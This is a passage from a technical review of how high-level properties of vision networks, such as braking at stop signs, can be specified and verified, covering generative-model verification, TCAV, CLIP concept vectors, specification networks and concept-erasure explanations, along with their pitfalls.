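For all three networks, fixing pixels 2 and 3 guarantees braking, and fixing only one of them doesn't. The contrastive explanations are also the same, {2} and {3}. Yet the network that uses only pixels 2 and 3 breaks the requirement, while the other two meet it. So the engineer can't tell which network they have, even from a complete list of the minimal explanations for this picture.

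With five pixels, the engineer could check all 32 pictures. With a real camera, a person has to look at the highlighted pixels and decide what they have in common with other pictures. One reader may see "a red octagon", another "the word STOP" and a third "something red on a pole". These descriptions lead to different predictions about a sign with faded letters or a red balloon, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one. The pixel positions don't carry over to other pictures either, since the pixels that show the sign in one picture may show the sky in the next.

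So the reader still chooses a concept, but doesn't record it. A user-supplied concept comes with labelled examples or a text description, which other people can inspect and dispute. When a reader glances at a patch and thinks "stop sign", there is no such record, so two engineers can approve the same explanation for different reasons without noticing.

### Properties that inputs can express

Some useful properties need no such interpretation, or use inputs that already have a meaning. The table lists the main kinds, most of which Cordeiro and colleagues discuss.

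| Property | Requirement | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | The output stays the same near one given input | The input, a distance measure and a radius |
| Global robustness | Any two inputs that are close together get similar outputs | A distance measure, a radius and a tolerance |
| Equivalence | Two networks give similar outputs for the same input | The second network and a tolerance |
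| Fairness over a column | Changing one column alone never changes the output | The column |
| Limits on the output | Inputs within certain ranges never lead to a certain output | The ranges and the output |

Robustness and equivalence can be defined for any network, whatever its inputs mean. But global robustness is very hard to satisfy. If a classifier of continuous inputs uses more than one class, its output must change at some boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version that allows such changes near the boundary.

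Fairness does depend on what an input means. If column i holds a loan applicant's sex, the property is

for every pair x, x′: if xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i, then f(x) = f(x′)

This works because the table has a column for sex. A network that evaluates applicants from photographs has no such column, so the property is as hard to write as the one about stop signs. Even for a table, the formula covers only direct use of the column, so a network could satisfy it and still rely on first names.

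The best-known network with meaningful inputs is part of ACAS Xu, a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. The network takes five measurements, including the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and recommends one of five actions, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the system wrote properties for it, one of which forbids "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. For a verifier, this property is written as a range for each of the five inputs and a condition on the output.

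The words "ahead" and "approaching" are easy to express as ranges because other equipment has already measured the angles and speeds. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that the network's inputs bypass the problem of perception completely. The property also assumes that these measurements are correct.

A high-level property can be stated in terms of pixels if somebody defines the concept in pixels. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a toy problem with black-and-white pictures in which every obstacle is one white pixel. The network must signal a change of direction if an obstacle lies in the lower half, so the pre-condition is that at least one pixel in the lower half is white.

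Even meaningful inputs can lead to meaningless counterexamples once they are encoded as numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no answer stored as 0 or 1. Verifiers often let it take any value in between, because proving the two cases separately takes much more computation. A counterexample may then contain the answer 0.97, which is neither yes nor no.

### Verifying over the parameters of a simulator

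The aircraft example suggests a way to handle cameras. An engineer can state the property in terms of distances and angles, and place a program that turns these quantities into pictures in front of the network. The program may be a simulator or a generative model, which is a network trained to produce pictures. Call it G. The property becomes

for every state s and every z in the allowed ranges: P holds of s and f(G(s, z))

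The state s contains quantities such as the distance to an obstacle, and z contains whatever else may change the picture. G produces the set of pictures, so nobody has to define it in pixels. If G is simple enough, a verifier can treat G and f as one function with only a few inputs.

Yang and Rinard's road example is a small case in which G is exact. They divided the camera's sideways positions and angles into 960,000 cells. For each cell, they calculated the range of brightness each pixel could have, and a verifier bounded the network's estimates over those ranges. Comparing these bounds with the true values in the cell gives a limit on the error. The limit for the sideways position was 12.66 units on a scale of 80, or about 63 centimetres on a scale of four metres. The largest error they found by sampling was 9.12 units, so the proved limit was not far above the true maximum error.

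#### A learned model of a runway

Katz and colleagues verified a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. They wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre. To state this over pixels, they would have had to define every picture that looks like a runway. Instead they trained a generative model on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The model takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two other numbers, called latent variables, and produces a picture of 8 by 16 pixels. The verifier then had four inputs instead of 128.

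They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts across the runway's width, provided that its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds.

These proofs cover only pictures that the generative model can produce. One version of the model produced only pictures taken between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out the dashes. Katz and colleagues rejected that version after measuring how far each training picture was from the nearest generated one. This test can't detect a kind of picture that is also missing from the training data, which came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because pictures near the limits had visible flaws, and nobody can say which runway conditions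 this excluded.

#### A model with named conditions

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object that such latent variables have no direct physical meaning, so a range of their values corresponds to no clear range of conditions. The paper's model instead uses physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated set of conditions.

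They tested a car that must stop before an obstacle. They divided the combinations of starting distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. The table shows their results for an older generative model of greyscale pictures and for their own model of colour pictures.

| Pictures | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Cells undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
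| Greyscale, older model | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

An earlier method left 38 per cent of the greyscale cells undecided. Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the verifier had not yet processed. There are many collisions, but most probably have little to do with the network, because even the strongest braking in the benchmark can't prevent a collision from roughly 32 per cent of the starting states.

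The new model also reproduces colour pictures more faithfully, scoring 0.823 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, compared with 0.489 for the older colour model. But both models imitate a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same limitation for generative models that represent real-world changes in a specification, because the guarantee depends on how accurately the model captures those changes.

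### Are these parameters concepts under another name?

The state variables are user-supplied concepts, because a person decided that "distance to the obstacle" matters and the training pictures are labelled with that distance. In a hand-written simulator, code replaces the labelled examples. Girard-Satabin and colleagues openly accept that, in their approach, a pedestrian is whatever pattern of pixels the simulator draws for one.

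Unnamed latent variables come closest to avoiding the choice of concepts, since nobody gave them a meaning. But they have the same weakness as a highlighted patch of pixels. To know what the proof covers, a person has to look at the generated pictures and interpret them.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) needs fewer named quantities. It starts from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real scene and bounds all the pictures a camera could take from a range of positions. The positions have a clear meaning, and nobody has to define the objects. But the result applies only to that scene, and somebody would still have to mark where the stop signs are to check a property about them.

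A generative model produces a picture from a concept, whereas a concept detector does the reverse. If the generative model is a simulator, the label is correct by construction, because the program drew the obstacle at the stated distance. A faulty detector misclassifies pictures, so the proof may not cover a real stop sign, or may require braking for a poster. A faulty generative model instead leaves out pictures that the camera will produce, or adds ones that it never will.

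A high-level property can be checked only if the vocabulary includes the concepts it refers to. Girard-Satabin and colleagues recall a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Test designers are unlikely to think of that combination. A proof over all truck colours and brightness levels would include it, but only if somebody had made both colour and brightness parameters. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic.

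To verify braking at stop signs this way, an engineer would need a simulator with parameters for the sign's position, angle, dirt and lighting. The term "stop sign" would then cover only the signs that the simulator's designers had drawn.

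## How do user-supplied concepts make high-level properties checkable?

A concept detector lets a specification refer to stop signs without a simulator or a description in pixels. But somebody first has to build the detector from labelled examples or a text description.

### Concept vectors from labelled examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to find a concept vector in a network that is already trained:

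1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped things, and pictures that don't.
2. Run all of them through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the examples with the concept. This is the concept vector c.

The network's weights stay fixed, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* emphasizes that nobody needs to have the concept in mind during training.

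The method's name, TCAV, stands for "testing with concept activation vectors". The test measures how often a small step in the direction c raises the network's score for a class k, such as "zebra":

TCAV(c, k) = (number of pictures in Xₖ with ∇hₖ(z) · c > 0) / (number of pictures in Xₖ)

Here Xₖ is the set of training pictures of class k, and z is a picture's activations at the chosen layer. The function hₖ computes the class score from z, and its gradient ∇hₖ(z) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The gradient's dot product with c is positive if a small step along c raises the score.

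For example, suppose a layer has two values, the zebra score is z₁ × z₂, and the vector c for "striped" is (1, 0). The gradient is (z₂, z₁), so its dot product with c is z₂. Four zebra pictures with z at (2, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (1, −1) give 1, 3, 2 and −1. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. If the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

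A vector fitted to meaningless examples can also score high by chance. To guard against this, Yeh and colleagues describe repeating the procedure with random pictures as the "concept" and accepting a real concept only if its score differs significantly from the scores from random pictures.

A high TCAV score shows that the class score is sensitive to the concept. It doesn't show that the output would change without the concept, or that the concept is enough to produce the output. Several concepts may also be mildly related to a prediction while the one that matters most is missing from the vocabulary. Yeh and colleagues therefore describe a completeness score, which measures how well the best possible classifier can do when it sees only the concept scores:

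completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, guessing is right 10 per cent of the time and predictions from the concept scores are right 70 per cent of the time, completeness is 60/80, or 0.75. Leaving out a single concept can reduce completeness from 1 to 0. In an example from the same review, a model receives several random yes-or-no inputs and outputs whether the number of yes inputs is odd. Completeness is 1 when every input is a concept, but 0 if any one is left out, because the missing input can always change whether the number is odd or even.

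### Concept vectors from text

Labelled examples take work to collect, and each new concept needs its own set. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, offers a cheaper way. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same embedding space. Training brings the vector of a picture and the vector of its caption close together in direction. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

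cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The text vector of "a photo of a metallic object" can therefore serve as a concept vector for "metallic". In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) average the vectors of dozens of such captions, because each wording gives a slightly different result.

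This vector lies in CLIP's embedding space, while the network under examination has its own. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) reports that a single linear layer can translate between the spaces of quite different vision models surprisingly well. The layer computes Mz + d from an embedding z. To fit it, one chooses the matrix M and the vector d that minimise the average of

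|M · encoder(x) + d − CLIP(x)|²

over a set of training pictures. The strength of a concept c in a picture x, as the examined network represents it, is then

strength(c, x) = cos(M · encoder(x) + d, c)

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses this method. The user supplies only a word, but the result also depends on the pictures used to train the map and on what CLIP learned about that word.

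Mangal and colleagues fitted such a map from ResNet18, a common image classifier, to CLIP. On test pictures, it accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. In one example, ResNet18 classifies a picture of a plane as a ship. CLIP classifies the picture correctly, but its classifier also outputs "ship" when given ResNet18's translated embedding. Mangal and colleagues take this as evidence that the two spaces don't match exactly. It is also somewhat reassuring, since an explanation of ResNet18 should preserve ResNet18's mistakes.

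### A second network as part of the specification

Xie and colleagues put the detector into the specification as a complete network. They call it a specification network, and their language for such specifications is NESAL, short for Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. With f as the driving network and g as a stop sign detector, the braking requirement becomes:

{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) and y₂ ← g(x₂)
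{if y₂ = yes, then y₁ = decelerate}

The top line is the pre-condition, which here requires both networks to receive the same picture. The middle line runs the networks and stores their outputs. The bottom line is the post-condition. A specification can include several detectors, and the same network can appear more than once, as in local robustness.

#### Turning the rule into a verifier's problem

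Checking the rule works as it does for a single network, except that the logical formula covers both f and g:

1. Every neuron in f and g gets a variable for its output. The variables of the input neurons hold the pixel values.
2. For each ReLU neuron, a constraint requires its variable to equal the ReLU of the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
3. Further constraints state the pre-condition and the opposite of the post-condition, so g must output "yes" and f must not output "decelerate".
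4. A solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints at once.

The rule holds if no such values exist. The solver treats the network under examination and the detector as one larger set of neurons, so Xie and colleagues could build their tool on an existing verifier, Marabou, without substantially changing its core.

For example, suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each between 0 and 1. The detector g outputs "yes" if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5, and f brakes if 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 2. Whenever g outputs "yes", x₁ must be at least 0.5, because x₂ can't exceed 1. Then 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so f brakes and the rule holds. If f's threshold were 2.2 instead, the input (0.5, 1) would be a counterexample. There, x₁ + x₂ is 1.5, so g outputs "yes", but 2x₁ + x₂ is only 2, so f doesn't brake.

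#### Results on digits and traffic signs

Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of property on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs.

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector finds class c, the network outputs c | Counterexamples, apart from one timeout | Proved for every network |
| If the input resembles the training data and the network outputs c, it does so with high confidence | Counterexamples in every case | Counterexamples in every case |
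| Two networks differ by at most ε | Counterexamples in every case | Counterexamples in every case |

The detector property is a simplified form of the stop sign rule. The proofs for traffic signs cover every possible picture of the given size, including random noise, even though nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the rule. But the pictures had only 16 by 16 pixels, and Xie and colleagues suspect that this low resolution explains the success. The networks were also small, with three hidden layers of 12 neurons each in the sign classifiers and three layers of five in the detectors.

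Xie and colleagues prove that f gives the right output whenever g detects the class. This would hold even if g never detected the class, and they give no accuracy figures for their detectors, so it is hard to tell how many real signs the proofs cover. Any conclusion about real signs assumes that g is right.

The user supplies both g and its training data. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that companies could publish such networks, or regulators and inspection bodies could provide them as a reference.

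#### Keeping the inputs realistic

A specification network can also describe which inputs the proof should cover. For the property about confidence, g is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. A poor reproduction suggests that the input is unlike the training data. The specification then requires a property P only where the reproduction is good:

if d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε, then P holds of x and f(x)

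When Xie and colleagues left out this condition for the digit networks, they found no counterexamples that looked close to the original data, and many looked like random noise. The two counterexamples they show from the version with the autoencoder look much more like digits, which makes them more useful to a developer. The autoencoder condition approximately defines the set of realistic pictures, but it adds another learned network and another threshold for the user to choose.

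### Comparing the strength of two concepts

A detector that outputs "yes" or "no" needs a threshold, and a small change in the threshold can change which pictures count as stop signs. Con_spec, the specification language of Mangal and colleagues, avoids this by comparing two concepts in the same picture. It has two basic statements:

- con₁ > con₂, the strength predicate, is true if con₁ is more strongly present in the picture than con₂.
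- predict(c) is true if the network outputs class c.

A user can combine these with "not", "and" and "or", which are enough to express "implies" as well. The standard example is a classifier of animals and vehicles with the rule

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

For example, a rule can require the concept "wheels" to be more strongly present than the concept "ears" whenever the network outputs "truck". Mangal and colleagues regard such a rule as a formal explanation because it requires the network to output "truck" for the right reasons. But as with any specification, the network could satisfy the rule without using either concept.

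Rules can also restrict the output based on which concepts a picture has. For example, if a picture has the concepts "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears", the output must be "truck" or "car". Here "has" means that the concept is stronger than every other concept on a list. If the list contained the whole vocabulary, no picture could have both "metallic" and "wheels", because each would have to be stronger than the other. In practice, the list therefore contains only concepts irrelevant to the picture.

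#### When a network satisfies a rule

A Con_spec rule is true or false only relative to two things that the user supplies. A concept map, rep, assigns each concept a function that computes its strength in a picture. An input scope, B, is the set of pictures that the rule covers. The network f satisfies the rule e if

for every x in B: e is true of f and x when rep supplies the concept strengths

The scope may be all possible inputs, a region or a list of test pictures. Any concept map fits the definition, including a separate network for each concept, as in Xie and colleagues' work. Mangal and colleagues use CLIP's text vectors with the linear map from the network's embedding. They say that a proof is sound only under this interpretation of the concepts.

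Their choice makes the check very cheap. Let w be the network's embedding and z = Mw + d its translation into CLIP's space. With a for wheels and b for ears, the strength predicate is

(z · a) / (|z| |a|) > (z · b) / (|z| |b|)

The length |z| appears on both sides and cancels. The lengths |a| and |b| are fixed numbers, so the remaining inequality is linear in z, and therefore also in w. The last part of the examined network is a single linear layer, so "the output is truck" is also a set of linear inequalities in w. The solver doesn't need to represent CLIP's image encoder or the many layers of ResNet18's encoder, and it took no more than a few seconds per rule.

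#### Rules about trucks and cars

Mangal and colleagues tested the method on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. People had labelled each photograph for 18 attributes, including "wheels", "ears" and "metallic". An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the class's training pictures had it. Each rule paired a relevant attribute with an irrelevant one, such as "wheels stronger than wings" for trucks. Trucks had six relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones, which gave 72 rules. The ten classes together gave 522.

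Before trying to prove any rules, they measured how often the rules held on test pictures. For trucks the rates were high, except for rules about text on the vehicle. This test checks the concept map as much as the network, since a rule may fail often because the concept's vector is poor. They tried to verify only rules that held on more than 95 per cent of training pictures.

The verification needs a region in the embedding space. For each class, the first region is a box that spans the smallest to the largest value of each of the 512 coordinates over all the pictures that the network assigned to that class. A smaller box covers only the correctly classified pictures, and a set of still smaller boxes covers groups of pictures with similar activation patterns. This gave 11 boxes for trucks and ten for cars.

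For trucks and cars, the solver could prove every rule in only three of the small boxes. Each of those contained a single embedding, so the proof amounts to a test on one picture. In the other boxes, some rules failed. The rules failed by less in the small boxes than in the large ones, and "rectangular stronger than patterned" came closest to holding for trucks. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions and compare the results to local robustness.

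A box can contain counterexamples even if every picture obeys the rule. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for wheels and one for ears. Two truck pictures at (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.2) both have stronger wheels than ears. But the box around them also contains (0.5, 0.6), where ears are stronger, although perhaps no photograph has that embedding. A box with 512 coordinates has 2⁵¹² corners but is defined by only a few thousand pictures. The failures are therefore weak evidence that the network breaks the rules on real trucks. Verification still needs a description of realistic pictures, now in terms of embeddings instead of pixels.

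Mangal and colleagues also examined CLIP itself as a classifier, using boxes around the average embedding of each class. Even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, the solver found a counterexample in every case. At two standard deviations, the violations were about 20 times as large. Such boxes can also leave out real pictures. About 95 per cent of a normally distributed variable's values are within two standard deviations of the average, but if an embedding had 512 such values that varied independently, almost no picture would have all of them in range. The values in real embeddings are not independent, so the share of pictures inside the box is probably higher, but it could still be small.

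### Removing concepts from an embedding

Another way to use concepts is to remove them and see whether the output changes. Canizales and colleagues do this to extend abductive and contrastive explanations from pixels to concepts. They erase a concept from the embedding by setting its strength to zero, whereas the pixel versions let a pixel vary.

A concept's strength can also be negative, when the embedding points away from the concept. For example, an explanation for a car may contain "flight (−)". Erasing "flight" raises its strength to zero.

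#### Three ways to erase a concept

Canizales and colleagues compare three erasure methods.

**Ortho**, which they developed, finds the embedding closest to the original that has a dot product of zero with each erased concept and the same dot product as before with every other concept. If the concept vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, this is simple subtraction:

r = z − (c · z) c

Concept vectors are usually not perpendicular, so removing one concept by simple subtraction also changes the embedding's dot products with others. Suppose "red" is (1, 0), "octagonal" is (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding is (1, 1). The embedding's dot product with "octagonal" is 1.4. Subtracting "red" leaves (0, 1), whose dot product with "octagonal" is 0.8. Ortho instead returns (0, 1.75), whose dot product is 0 with "red" and still 1.4 with "octagonal".

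**SPLiCE** approximates the embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights. To erase a concept, it sets that concept's weight to zero and adds up the rest. Because of the approximation, the embedding can change even when no concept is erased. For VGG19, an older image classifier, the approximation alone often changed the output, so Canizales and colleagues did not use SPLiCE on that model.

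**LEACE** uses examples labelled for whether the concept is present. It changes the embeddings as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect the concept in them. It needs a new calculation for every combination of concepts, so it is by far the slowest of the three in a large search.

The methods work in CLIP's space, and a second linear map returns the edited embedding to the examined network. Canizales and colleagues checked this step with detectors trained on labelled examples. In one test on pictures with wheels, erasing "wheels" lowered the detector's score for wheels from 0.92 to 0.79. Erasing "ears", which the pictures did not show, also lowered the wheels score, to 0.84. The method passed because the check required only that the score fall, but a score of 0.79 suggests that much of the concept remained. An explanation that describes wheels as "erased" may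 therefore mean that they were only partly removed.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations with concepts

Let z be the embedding of one picture and k the network's output. A set S of concepts is sufficient for k if

for every set E of concepts outside S: head(erase(z, E)) = k

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of this kind. A set C can alter the output if

there is a set E inside C with head(erase(z, E)) ≠ k

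and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set that can do so. These definitions follow the ones for input features, but a feature can take any value in its range, while a concept can only stay as it is or disappear. No verifier is necessary, because the number of edited embeddings is finite and a computer can run the head on each one.

With 300 concepts, ten of them in S, there are still 2²⁹⁰ ways to erase some of the others, far too many to try. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that if it outputs k after some concepts are erased, it still outputs k when any of them are restored. It is then enough to erase everything outside S together and run the head once. If the output is still k, S is sufficient, because restoring concepts can't change the output. A contrastive explanation can likewise be checked by erasing all of C together.

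#### What happens if the assumption is wrong

Suppose a vocabulary has three concepts, "red", "octagonal" and "billboard", and a picture contains all three. The network outputs "stop sign" for some combinations only:

| Concepts that remain | Output |
|---|---|
| red, octagonal, billboard | stop sign |
| red, octagonal | stop sign |
| octagonal, billboard | no stop sign |
| octagonal | stop sign |
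| any set without octagonal | no stop sign |

The quick check for {octagonal} erases "red" and "billboard", gets "stop sign" and accepts the set as sufficient. But restoring "billboard" while "red" stays erased changes the output, so this head is not monotonic and {octagonal} is not sufficient. The correct abductive explanation is {red, octagonal}.

Contrastive explanations are safer because, if the quick check changes the output, the edited embedding shows that the output can change. Canizales and colleagues prove that the quick check gives the correct minimal contrastive explanations without monotonicity, as long as it also covers every smaller set. A procedure that removes one concept at a time from the set doesn't check them all. For example, editing three concepts together may change the output, and so may editing one of them alone, while editing any two does not. The procedure would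 then stop at three concepts even though one is enough.

The evidence for monotonicity is only empirical. Canizales and colleagues took explanations that applied to many pictures, added up to ten random concepts one by one and repeated the quick check. The result stayed the same in 52.5 to 99.1 per cent of checks for abductive explanations, depending on the network and the set of pictures, and in 72.0 to 93.9 per cent for contrastive ones. The higher figures fit their claim that the abductive property holds in the great majority of cases near the tested one, but at 52.5 per cent the reported "sufficient" sets fail almost half the time.

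#### Five models and their vocabularies

The experiments used RIVAL-10 and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures in ten categories of land use.

| Model | Pictures | Concepts in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without further training | Both collections | 150 |
| ResNet18 | RIVAL-10 | 300 |
| ResNet18 | EuroSAT | 300 |
| VGG19 | RIVAL-10 | 200 |
| VGG19 | EuroSAT | 200 |

The vocabularies came from about 13,000 words that are common in picture captions. Canizales and colleagues removed function words, near-duplicates and words too similar to the class names, which left 1,500 concepts. For each model, they kept the concepts with the greatest average strength, positive or negative. To choose the vocabulary's size, they erased all its concepts and counted how often the output changed, because a vocabulary can't explain a prediction that stays the same without it. For CLIP, erasing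 150 concepts was enough to change the output for at least 75 per cent of pictures with each of the three erasure methods. Erasing larger vocabularies changed the output more often, but larger vocabularies also made the search for explanations slower.

Canizales and colleagues wanted to explain a network's general behavior, such as "correctly classifies cars" or "mistakes lakes for pasture", rather than its output on a single picture. They computed explanations for up to 700 pictures on which the network showed the same behavior and counted how often each explanation occurred.

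#### How many explanations there are

The explanations came from three search methods. The first tries every set of at most two concepts. The second uses the hitting-set rule that links abductive and contrastive explanations, and runs for up to 250 rounds. The third takes the explanations found by the second and tests each one on all the other pictures with the same behavior. The table shows the average number of explanations per picture for cars that ResNet18 classified correctly.

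| Kind and erasure method | At most two concepts | Hitting sets | Hitting sets, shared across pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive, Ortho | 216.2 | 42.5 | 547.7 |
| Abductive, SPLiCE | 0.0 | 31.6 | 91.6 |
| Contrastive, Ortho | 3.5 | 8.0 | 1,601.7 |
| Contrastive, SPLiCE | 10.4 | 16.4 | 56.2 |
| Contrastive, LEACE | 258.6 | 3.0 | 167.3 |

For VGG19's mistakes with lakes, Ortho with sharing gave more than 10,000 abductive explanations per picture, while LEACE gave none within the limits. The table uses the same network and pictures throughout, so the differences come entirely from the methods. A short list of explanations may only mean that the search stopped early.

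The choice of erasure method also changes which concepts seem to make the network output "car". For the same pictures of cars, the most common contrastive explanation with LEACE was "wheel" and the absence of "barrier", which applied to 89 per cent of them. With SPLiCE, it was "civic", probably from the name of a car model, which applied to 47 per cent. With Ortho, it was a set of six concepts, including "drive" and the absence of "animal" and "farm", which applied to 19 per cent.

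#### Generality, coverage and irrelevant concepts

To test whether the explanations generalize, Canizales and colleagues randomly split the pictures of each behavior into two groups and compared the most common explanations in each. In most cases these were largely the same, so they don't depend on a few particular pictures. But both groups share the network, concept vectors and maps, so an error in any of these would appear in both.

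Coverage was also high. In the four behaviors examined most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every picture under at least one erasure method. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more pictures than longer ones. For correctly classified cars, keeping only "taxi" and erasing the other 299 concepts preserved the output in 86 per cent of pictures. When Canizales and colleagues mixed pictures from different behaviors, each explanation covered a smaller share, which suggests that the explanations are specific to a behavior.

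They then asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant to each behavior. Most explanations used mainly relevant concepts, but many mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. One common explanation for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". For satellite pictures of annual crops that VGG19 classified correctly, "jacket" alone was sufficient in 88 per cent of cases and "ghost" alone in 86 per cent, according to the quick check.

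Canizales and colleagues suggest that such results can reveal spurious reasoning in a network. But fields of crops don't contain ghosts, so the concept vector for "ghost" may point in a direction that the network uses for something else. VGG19 had the most irrelevant concepts, and its map to CLIP, which compresses 4,096 values into 512, was the least accurate. Canizales and colleagues think this map, rather than the network's own logic, may be responsible for the irrelevant concepts.

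#### From the embedding back to the picture

A contrastive explanation shows that a particular edit of one embedding changes the output. An abductive explanation is a claim about many edits of the same embedding, and it depends on monotonicity. Neither covers untested pictures, so the counts over a behavior are statistics, not proofs. The user supplies the vocabulary, captions, erasure method and search limits, and LEACE also needs labelled examples.

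Canizales and colleagues also tested whether the explanations hold when the picture itself is changed. They took contrastive explanations, such as {sea, freight} for a ship, and used an image generator to remove those things from the pictures. Erasing the concepts from the embedding had changed the output, but 96 per cent of the edited pictures kept their original class. The removed concepts were still present in the edited pictures' embeddings. They conclude that the encoder infers concepts from context, so a ship on a white background still produces an embedding with some "sea" in it. The vector for "sea" may also partly represent ships, which would have the same effect. A person who takes "without sea and freight, the network would not output ship" to refer to the sea and freight in the picture will therefore usually be wrong.

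## How can the user's choice of concepts produce a misleading explanation?

A poor choice of concepts, examples, or method for finding the concepts in the embedding can produce an explanation that looks sensible but is wrong.

### A cause that nobody named

TCAV and similar methods test whether a given concept matters for a given class. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that a person has to think of each concept to test. The number of possible concepts is unlimited, and people may not think of the one behind a prediction.

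For example, suppose a photo agency supplied most of the stop sign pictures in a training set and printed its watermark in a corner of each. The network learns to output "stop sign" exactly when it finds the watermark. Somebody then tests it on 200 pictures from the same collection:

| Picture | Watermark | Number of pictures | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | yes | 95 | stop sign |
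| Stop sign | no | 5 | no stop sign |
| Other sign | yes | 5 | stop sign |
| Other sign | no | 95 | no stop sign |

The vocabulary is "red" and "octagonal", and only the stop signs are octagonal. The rule "octagonal, therefore stop sign" holds for 95 of the 100 octagonal pictures, and "not octagonal, therefore not a stop sign" holds for 95 of the other 100. An auditor would probably conclude that the network recognises octagons and makes a few mistakes. But the network relies on a watermark, so it would never output "stop sign" on the road, where signs have no watermark.

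The completeness score doesn't reveal the problem either. With an accurate octagon detector, the shape alone gives the right answer for all 200 pictures, and the network gives it for only 190. The auditor's best chance is to look closely at the ten pictures that break the rules and notice the watermark. An abductive explanation in pixels would point to the corner even if nobody had named a watermark, but a person would still have to recognise what is there.

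Ghorbani and colleagues found that in Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of 50 training pictures they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. A user who tested only "ball", "hoop" and "court" might have found good scores for all three and never learned about the jerseys. The researchers' method extracts candidate concepts from the pictures, so nobody had to think of jerseys in advance.

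### Different examples, different explanations

Even when the vocabulary is adequate, the explanation depends on the probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two probe datasets to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, with 10,103, both with labels for objects and their parts. For each kind of scene, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from the labels, and took the concepts with the largest weights as the explanation.

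| Scene | Explanation with ADE20k | Explanation with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, street light | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

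(The paper's introduction lists "skate-board" for the hockey arena instead of "scoreboard".) Some of these differences may be omissions again, since the linear model can use "ice rink" only if the dataset has enough pictures with that label. But the datasets also produced different vectors for concepts that are common in the data. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 such concepts on each dataset. The vectors worked reasonably well on their own data, scoring a picture with the concept higher than one without it about 90 per cent of the time. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular.

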